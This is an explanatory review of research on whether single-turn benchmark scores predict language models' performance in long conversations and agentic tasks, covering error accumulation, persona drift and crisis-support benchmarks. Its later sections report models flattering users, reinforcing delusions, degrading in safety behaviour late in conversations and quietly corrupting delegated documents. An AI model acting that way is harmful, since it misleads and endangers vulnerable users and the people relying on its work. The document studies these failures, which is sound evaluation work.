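A model's multi-turn score is its single-turn score plus a change, which is usually negative. If the change is unrelated to the single-turn score, the correlation between the two scores is:

*r* = σ<sub>S</sub> / √(σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>D</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>S</sub> is the standard deviation of the models' single-turn scores and σ<sub>D</sub> is the standard deviation of the changes. The average change doesn't appear in the formula, so the size of the average loss doesn't affect the correlation.

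In Graf and colleagues' test, σ<sub>S</sub> is 24.6 points and σ<sub>D</sub> is 3.0, which gives 0.99. For the nine models that did best on software commands, σ<sub>S</sub> is 1.6 and σ<sub>D</sub> is 14.9, which gives 0.11, close to the actual 0.10.

A high correlation can therefore come mostly from including very weak and very strong models. The same effect lowers correlations in aphasia clinics, where the range of patients is restricted. A ceiling on test scores also weakens the correlation among strong models, because two models that both solve nearly every problem get similar scores even if one is considerably better. People who need a model usually choose among a few of the best, so the low correlations are often more relevant to them than the high ones.

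### Other kinds of conversation

Newer experiments also show that the model with the best single-turn score does not always lose the least over multiple turns. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Grok 4.5 had the highest single-turn (FULL) score of five models but lost 16.4 points in the multi-turn (SHARDED) setting, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tests how models handle risky requests from teenagers, also reports changes in rank. The rank correlation between its single-turn and multi-turn scores was 0.73. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth in the single-turn test to first in the multi-turn test, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

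*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested models on questions that patients had asked doctors on an online forum, including their follow-up questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.3. By the third question, GPT-5's score had fallen by 16.2 points and Claude Haiku's by 25.0, which widened the gap between them from about three points to almost twelve. Of the models tested, these two had the highest opening scores and the largest drops. But high scores have more room to fall, and follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones.

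Which model is better in conversation may also depend on the skill being tested. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns and scored six skills separately. Rank correlations between skills ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, and no model led in all six. GPT-5.5 was the best overall, and it beat Grok 4.5 by 71.2 to 48.9 at using details the user had mentioned in passing, such as taking the user's cat into account when later asked to recommend flowers. But Grok 4.5 won by 78.0 to 69.0 at working out which earlier topic the user was referring to.

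The choice of single-turn test matters too. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared a multi-turn ranking of five models (ten pairs) in European languages with four other rankings.

| Other ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, based on people's votes | 0.60 | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 0.40 | 7 |
| HLE, difficult questions from many fields | 0.20 | 6 |
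| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online | 0.00 | 5 |

The BrowseComp ranking did no better than guessing. These numbers are too small for firm conclusions, but they fit the idea that a test predicts best when it resembles the intended use.

### A common factor across benchmarks

Single-turn tests predict multi-turn performance across a wide range of models partly because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

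Researchers often summarise this pattern with a principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Four benchmarks that all correlate at 0.9 would give a share of 92.5 per cent. Four unrelated ones would give 25 per cent.

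*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Comparable analyses of human intelligence tests typically give 40 to 60 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and attributed 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to one factor.

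These figures partly reflect progress over time. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations even between quite different skills. Krakauer grouped models by release period and found that the first component's share on four benchmarks was 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent for the newest group. That group had only four models, too few to establish a decline, although one would be expected when models are closer in age and ability.

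Some studies find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes work by Burnell and colleagues that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors were related, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one general factor fitted its data, but some benchmarks with similar content were still linked after accounting for that factor.

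Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for a common factor. The "deep" explanation is that models have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, while the "contingent" one is that developers work on many separate abilities at once, so all the scores rise together. The essay also reports a small second component that sets Anthropic's Claude models apart. It is high for models that are good at carrying out tasks with software but weaker at vision and some mathematics. The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because it matches what Anthropic has chosen to work on. If that explanation is right, single-turn scores will track conversational ability only while developers improve both.

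### Benchmarks and people's preferences

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmarks with people's ratings of more than 11,000 single-turn and 2,000 multi-turn dialogues. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings, although models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse safety ratings. The study covered only four Llama 2 models that differed mainly in size, so almost any measures that improve with size would correlate across them.

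Studies with more varied models find somewhat lower correlations. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between benchmark scores and user satisfaction for seven models that process audio. *RSI Arena* (2026) found a correlation of 0.73 between ten models' progress on benchmarks and people's ratings, just above the 0.65 needed for statistical significance. Two benchmarks in which a language model rates chat replies had higher correlations, 0.95 and 0.85.

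People's preferences are also an imperfect standard. When two answers in *RSI Arena* differed in length, the longer one won 72 per cent of the decisive votes. A test may therefore predict ratings well partly because it gives long answers higher scores. Laban and colleagues found that long answers went with lower scores on most of their multi-turn tasks.

### Training for conversation

Training can change a model's multi-turn score while leaving its single-turn score almost the same. Graf and colleagues further trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 synthetic conversations, which they made by putting related or reworded requests before real user requests. They also tried a mixture that added conversations in which a language model played the user, and a version of that mixture cut down to single turns.

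| Further training | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| 10,000 synthetic conversations | 25.1 | 24.1 | 42.9 |
| Mixture, up to eight turns | 25.6 | 20.7 | 41.9 |
| Mixture, cut to one turn | 25.5 | 16.9 | 40.2 |

Training on synthetic conversations reduced the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn scores from 13.9 points to 1.0. The single-turn scores were nearly equal before and after this training, so comparing them would not have revealed that the trained model did more than twice as well in conversation.

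However, the single-turn version of the mixture produced most of the improvement in the model's score against itself and more than half of the improvement in its multi-turn score, so the model may have needed more practice at chat in general. The training also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 66.7 to 61.4. When Graf and colleagues instead added conversations at a later stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, its score against itself rose from 35.0 to 41.2 and its general knowledge score hardly changed.

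Training also helps when the user reveals a task gradually. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for all the details and then answer as they would have in a single turn. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in SHARDED conversations from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. The training did not teach the model better answers than it could already give, so a developer can greatly improve a model's performance in conversation without making it better at the underlying tasks.

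## Do a model's errors build up over long interactions?

A model's errors build up over long interactions, but seldom at a constant rate, so a short test is a poor guide to the damage by the end. When models edited documents 20 times, the best ones lost about a quarter of the content, which was less than expected from their early losses. In a simpler arithmetic test, some models did much worse than expected from their first answers, partly because having their own mistakes in the input made further mistakes more likely.

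Most of the conversations in the last two sections had fewer than ten turns. An AI agent (a language model that uses software to carry out a task) may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work.

### How small errors multiply

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, that a single mistake spoils the task, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the longest task the model can complete that often:

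*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to its test score but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They don't expect real models to follow it exactly, because a model may correct its mistakes and its accuracy may change during a task.

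A mistake can also lead to a situation the model doesn't know how to handle. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the penalty for each step is at most 1. They proved that the program's expected total penalty over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most ε*T*².

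Errors can grow with the square of the number of steps because the program can't recover from them. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a careful driver who always stays near the middle of the lane. Those recordings never show how to get back from the edge of the road. If the program has a 1 per cent chance of drifting off at each step, the expected number of bad steps depends heavily on whether it can get back.

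| Steps | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |

If a driving program doesn't recover from its mistakes, doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. The longer drive has twice as many chances to go wrong, and each mistake spoils about twice as many of the steps that follow. If the program does recover, the number of bad steps only doubles. Growth with the square of the drive's length is an upper limit rather than a prediction.

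Language models start out as imitators too, because developers first train them to predict text that people wrote, which doesn't contain the model's own mistakes. Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own output and gets a reward for success, so it has a chance to learn to recover from its mistakes.

### Twenty edits to a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors accumulate when people have a language model make a long series of edits without checking its work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and Python programming to crystallography and music notation. It has 310 sets of real documents, with five to ten editing tasks for each set.

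Every task comes with an instruction to undo it. In one example, the model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense. It then gets those files and merges them back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so the researchers can measure errors without writing a correct answer for each edit. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, for 20 edits in all.

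The researchers wrote software for each field that extracts a document's content and compares it with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40 per cent of the score, the steps for 40 and the tips for 20. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score.

Each edit took place in a fresh session, where the model received only the current documents and one instruction. The damage therefore accumulated in the documents rather than in the conversation. Starting a new conversation, the remedy from the SHARDED experiment, would not help here because the new session would begin with the damaged documents.

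All 19 models lost content, and their average score after 20 edits was about 50 out of 100. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, scored 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5, an average loss of 25 per cent. Results varied greatly between fields. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Python was the only field in which most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

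A few bad edits caused most of the damage. Drops of ten points or more in a single round trip accounted for over 80 per cent of every model's total loss. Between these drops, a document often came back almost intact, so a user who checked one or two edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly changed it, which is harder to notice.

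Each score covers two edits, so it can't show which of them caused an error, and a model could score well by making a poor edit that is easy to undo. When the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify more than 12,000 edits, it rated 94 per cent as at least partial attempts at the instruction, and about one in six as only partial. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate how well models do the full task.

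Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from the research team, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work and using specialised tools. Newer models probably also do less damage. GPT 4o scored 14.7, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

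### Does the damage compound at a constant rate?

If a model preserved the same share of a document in every round trip, its score after one round trip would be enough to predict its score after ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 after one, so its predicted score after ten would be 100 × 0.968¹⁰, or 72.2. The table shows this calculation for the published scores of seven models.

| Model | After 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Observed after 20 |
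|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 30.8 | 49.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 0.0 | 14.7 |

All 19 models ended 7 to 31 points above the prediction. The loss slowed as the edits went on. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 per cent of the content in its first round trip, but 0.8 per cent of what remained in its last.

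One likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard documents. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 10 per cent in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 95, and compounding that 5 per cent loss predicts 60 after ten. But the easy documents are still at 100 and the hard ones are at 35, so the true average is 67.

The large drops fit this explanation. GPT 5.4 had a large drop in the first round trip in 13.9 per cent of its runs. If the risk had been the same for every document and every round trip, 78 per cent of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 55 per cent did. The documents that got through the early edits without a large drop seem to have been less prone to them.

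Repetition may also have slowed the loss. Each set of documents had at most ten tasks, and usually fewer, so models had to repeat some edits, and a repeated edit can't destroy details that are already gone. But the loss continued when Laban and colleagues extended the experiment to 100 edits. The best of four models scored about 73 after 20 edits and 59 after 100.

Ross and Bagnell's car example suggests that damage might instead speed up, because a damaged document is harder to edit correctly. GPT 5.4 judged that about 8 per cent of the lowest-scoring edits had become impossible because earlier errors had removed something they needed. But this effect was too small to stop the damage from slowing on average.

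### What a short test misses

The DELEGATE-52 paper states in its introduction that performance after two edits does not predict performance after 20. Its results section makes the weaker claim that early performance is "not always predictive", which fits the data better. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.97, and 161 of the 171 pairs of models are in the same order after 20 edits as after two. The short test therefore predicted the ranking of this wide range of models very well, although it predicted their actual scores poorly.

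The score after two edits was much less useful for choosing among models that started close together. Five of these models were within 2.8 points of each other after two edits, but up to 15.8 points apart after 20.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 6 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 71.6 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 83.0 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 78.0 | 60.5 |
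| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 70.9 | 49.5 |

The order after two edits matches the final order in only five of the ten pairs, no better than guessing. These five models are a striking case, not a random sample, but they show the risk of relying on a small early difference. GPT 5 led Kimi K2.5 by 0.4 points after two edits but finished 15.8 points behind. After six edits, eight of the ten pairs were in their final order, so a somewhat longer test would have avoided most of the ranking mistakes.

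In another example from Laban and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash starts 6.4 points behind Mistral Large 3 and finishes 0.3 points ahead, so the two end roughly level.

Short tests also understate the effects of document length and unneeded files. After two edits, GPT 5.4 scored 7 points higher on 1,000-token documents than on 10,000-token ones. After 20 edits, the gap was more than 31 points. The main experiment included related files that the model didn't need. Removing them raised GPT 5.2's score by less than a point after two edits but by more than eight after 20.

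Four GPT models scored about six points lower on average when they could run code and read and write files than when they had no tools. The researchers gave them only a basic system for using the tools, and it made the models process two to five times as much text.

### Long inputs

A model may do worse late in a task simply because it has more text to read. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested this with 18 models. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered, such as what writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. They changed only the amount of other text, so a lower score could not come from a harder question.

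Scores fell as the text grew longer, and they fell faster when the question had less in common with the wording of the hidden sentence. The sentence's position made no notable difference. Adding one misleading sentence, such as one about advice from a college professor, lowered scores, and adding four lowered them further. This effect was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

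These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may handle far longer texts. But the result matters for long conversations because the history grows with every turn, even when it contains no errors.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the task needs no planning or outside knowledge, errors in later turns are failures to keep carrying out simple steps.

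All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Under the simple formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would not have reached that point until turn 69, while a model that reached it by turn 15 would have an accuracy of about 95 per cent. First-step accuracy therefore greatly overstated how reliable the model would be over a long run.

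Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as a failure.

To find out why accuracy falls over long interactions, Sinha and colleagues edited the history to control how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even with no wrong answers, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text matters. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and explain that a model tends to continue a text in the most likely way, which after many mistakes is likely to include more mistakes.

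Larger models performed better in long interactions, but they were no better at handling mistakes in the history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors.

Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier totals. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason, which is consistent with the experiments that removed models' own replies from conversations. Asking these models to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

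Reasoning models may still be vulnerable to their own mistakes in other tasks. Adding up numbers has one correct next step, whereas a wrong assumption in a long project can shape the whole plan. Reasoning models also lost about as much performance as other models in the original SHARDED experiment.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in roughly 9,800 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 one in roughly 1,900. Both would be more than 99.9 per cent accurate per step, so their scores on a test of single additions would be almost the same.

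### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Agents attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR fits a curve to their results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

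Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so METR calls *h* the 50 per cent time horizon. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so *h* describes how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it works. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model could make a thousand edits without damaging a file.

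Long tasks are hard for reasons other than accumulated slips. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every failure came from independent slips at each step, only about 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks would have had the same result every time, assuming six attempts per task, METR's current number. Some tasks seem to contain a step the model can't do at all, and longer tasks are more likely to include one.

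Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

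The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

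OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the work that the company's researchers give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

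The longer tasks take about twice as long, so if errors compounded at a constant rate, the success rate on them would be the square of the rate on the shorter tasks. That would give 5 per cent in March and 21 per cent in October. The actual rates were well above these, so success fell more slowly than constant compounding predicts, as it did with the edited documents. This may be partly because researchers choose longer tasks that they expect an agent to manage. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

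## Do a model's manner and safeguards last through a long conversation?

A model's manner often changes during a long conversation, although some models hardly change and the change can level off. Safeguards can also become less reliable, but it is harder to say when or by how much. Capability scores are of little use for predicting either change.

### What models can do and what they usually do

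A capability score measures what a model can do, whereas tone, agreement with the user and care for someone in a crisis are part of how the model usually behaves. The difference is similar to that between maximum and typical performance at work. For example, a model may be able to give the number of a suicide helpline but still leave it out of a reply.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with 22 models in *DistressBench*. They took replies to people in crisis that had failed a criterion set by clinicians, and paired each with a reply that met it. They asked the model that wrote the failed reply to choose the better of the two without giving it the criterion. In a separate test, they gave it the criterion and asked which reply met it. When failures were weighted by importance, 85 per cent of the total came from cases where the model could identify the reply that met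 the criterion but did not prefer it, and only 4 per cent from cases where it could not tell the two apart.

The models often argued that the missing step was unnecessary, and they may sometimes have been right. Style also affected their choices. They preferred the better reply 34 per cent of the time when another model wrote it, compared with 10 per cent when clinicians did. Still, a test of whether a model can recognise what clinicians want would have missed most of these failures.

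### Drift from a character

Persona drift is a gradual departure from the character a developer or user has assigned, or from a model's default manner as a helpful assistant. One way to measure it is to ask the same questions at intervals. *SPASM* (2026) asks about the character's concerns, emotions and motivation, converts each answer into an embedding, and compares it with the embedding of the first answer:

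drift<sub>t</sub> = 1 − (**e**<sub>t</sub> · **e**<sub>0</sub>) / (|**e**<sub>t</sub>| |**e**<sub>0</sub>|)

Drift is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as the answers differ more in meaning. But an answer can change for a good reason. For example, a character who was worried about an exam should stop worrying once the user tells her she has passed.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures drift inside the model, using its activations, the numbers it computes while generating a reply. It tracks how far these lie along a direction that separates the usual assistant from other roles. In three open models, activations moved away from the assistant most often in conversations about philosophy and in those that resembled therapy, and generally stayed stable in coding conversations. Users wouldn't necessarily notice such a shift, but a test made up of coding conversations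 could miss drift in the conversations where vulnerable people are most likely to encounter it.

A model's manner isn't always stable in long coding sessions either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long sessions as coding agents. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to a set of five questions changed substantially, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no detectable change. Some reasoning models drifted strongly and others weakly, and a model's family didn't predict its drift any better. The changes mainly affected tone and how the models described themselves. Replacing the history with a summary did not reliably undo them, although condensing the history had helped models complete tasks.

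According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), earlier research found that models drift significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the original instructions become a smaller share of the text the model reads. If the instructions take up 200 tokens and each exchange adds 300, they make up 40 per cent of the text after one exchange and about 8 per cent after eight. If this is the cause, we might expect drift to keep growing.

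### Evidence that drift can level off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found no steady growth over eight to ten turns. At each turn they compared the tested model's probabilities for the next token, *q*(*y*), with those of GPT-4.1, *p*(*y*). GPT-4.1 received the same history and the user's original goal. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ<sub>y</sub> *q*(*y*) ln(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

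*D* is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities. If the tested model gives one word a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, while GPT-4.1 gives each 50 per cent, *D* is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

In one task, the models had to write three bullet points in a formal tone while the user pressed for a more conversational one. In another, they played customers who were shopping or booking flights. For two Llama 3.1 models and one Qwen 2 model, *D* fluctuated but did not rise steadily. Reminding the models of the goal lowered *D*, by up to 30 per cent for the smaller Llama model, though in some cases it rose again later.

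Drift can level off if something in the conversation, such as the user's latest request, counteracts it. For example, if each turn adds one unit of drift but also removes a fifth of the drift already there, the total approaches five units.

| Turns | Drift with no pull back | Drift with a pull of one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 40 | 5.0 |

A ten-turn test would capture about 90 per cent of the drift at turn 40 if drift levels off this way, but only a quarter if it grows steadily.

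Dongre and colleagues looked for a pull by checking whether *D* tended to fall after it had been high. This check is weak because, in noisy measurements, an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one even when drift grows steadily. The flat curves are better evidence, but they come from small, older models and short conversations. *D* also includes any lasting difference between a model and GPT-4.1, so a high, flat curve may mean that the model behaved differently from the start.

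### Two copies of a model in conversation

Researchers also study a model's tendencies by having two copies of it talk to each other. Even when they start differently, these conversations sometimes settle into recurring themes, called attractor states.

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of experiments by Anthropic, describes 200 conversations per model, each lasting 30 turns. The models' only instruction was that they could act freely. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72 per cent, and for Claude Opus 4, at about 35 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5's most common topic was the conversation itself.

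Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes a similar experiment. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison quotes a line from it in which the model calls its existence "a waiting room by design" because it exists only while someone is talking to it.

One explanation, discussed in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), is that without a human partner, a model's character moves towards whatever its training reinforced most. Some apparent themes may instead come from the model mishandling the chat format. A comment on the LessWrong post *Models have some pretty funny attractor states* points to a reply beginning with a marker that normally opens the human's turn.

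A single reply can't reveal these themes. But a person brings up new topics and can end the conversation at any time, so the experiments don't show how often the themes would appear in ordinary use.

### Agreement with false or harmful beliefs

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy may make persona drift worse, because training rewards replies that people expect and approve of.

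To measure whether a model agrees more as a conversation goes on, a researcher could have the user state the same false belief at the first turn in some conversations and the twentieth in others, then compare how often the model agrees. Some of the long conversations would need to be neutral until that point, so that the researcher could separate the effect of length from that of repeated persuasion.

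Rein and colleagues published 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which trained testers tried to provoke failures in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers report sycophancy in 15 of them, reinforcement of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) in ten and emotional dependency in ten. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when each failure began or whether the problem grew as the conversation went on. They also don't show how often ordinary users would meet such failures, since the testers were looking for them.

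OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example of how a model can reinforce a delusion. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says enthusiastically that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and ask curious questions, which could strengthen the belief. OpenAI wanted the model to recommend rest and explain that lack of sleep is dangerous.

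### Support for people in distress

Good support for someone in a crisis includes recognising their distress, responding with empathy, helping to calm the situation and directing them to human help. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

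OpenAI later reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that an October update led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that compliance in suicide-related conversations rose from 77 to 91 per cent, and that OpenAI reported over 95 per cent reliability in longer, more challenging conversations.

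OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports further gains in long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually. The share of safe responses rose by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports gains on similar tests, where usually no single message reveals the user's intent.

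These tests check whether a model can connect clues spread across a conversation, which no single-turn test can measure. OpenAI described a different failure in 2025, in which the user had stated the intent clearly and the model responded well at first. To measure that failure, researchers need to compare responses to the same disclosure early and late in a conversation. A high pass rate in long conversations is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the model responds worse late in a conversation than early on.

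An independent evaluation by Transluce, a research organisation, also found improvement. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role play about suicide.

### What DistressBench measured

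DistressBench compares single-turn and multi-turn support directly. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and set criteria for a good reply, each with a weight for its importance. If *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of criterion *i*, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is:

*S* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>

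Suppose acknowledging the user's pain has a weight of 12 and giving a helpline number has a weight of 18. A reply that does only the first scores 12/30, or 0.40. Three language models judge whether the reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides.

The best of the 25 models scored 0.884 and the median scored 0.714. Models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step the clinicians wanted for directing the user to help. Most of these replies offered some route to human help, but it was often incomplete or too general.

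The average score was 0.742 for the 299 single-turn conversations and 0.685 for the 419 multi-turn ones. Rein and colleagues don't attribute this gap to conversation length. The two groups contain different situations, so the multi-turn ones may be harder or have stricter criteria. The experiment that split one maths problem into several messages avoided this difficulty because the task stayed the same.

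The scoring rule may also contribute to the gap. Only the last reply counts, so a model that gives a helpline number in its second reply and doesn't repeat it in its third gets no credit. When the researchers gave credit for meeting a criterion at any turn, models met an additional 13.5 per cent of criteria. Someone who received the number a minute earlier can still use it, though the last reply matters because it is what the user has just read.

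DistressBench also provides little evidence about long conversations. All but three of its multi-turn conversations have exactly three user messages, which stay the same whatever the model replies.

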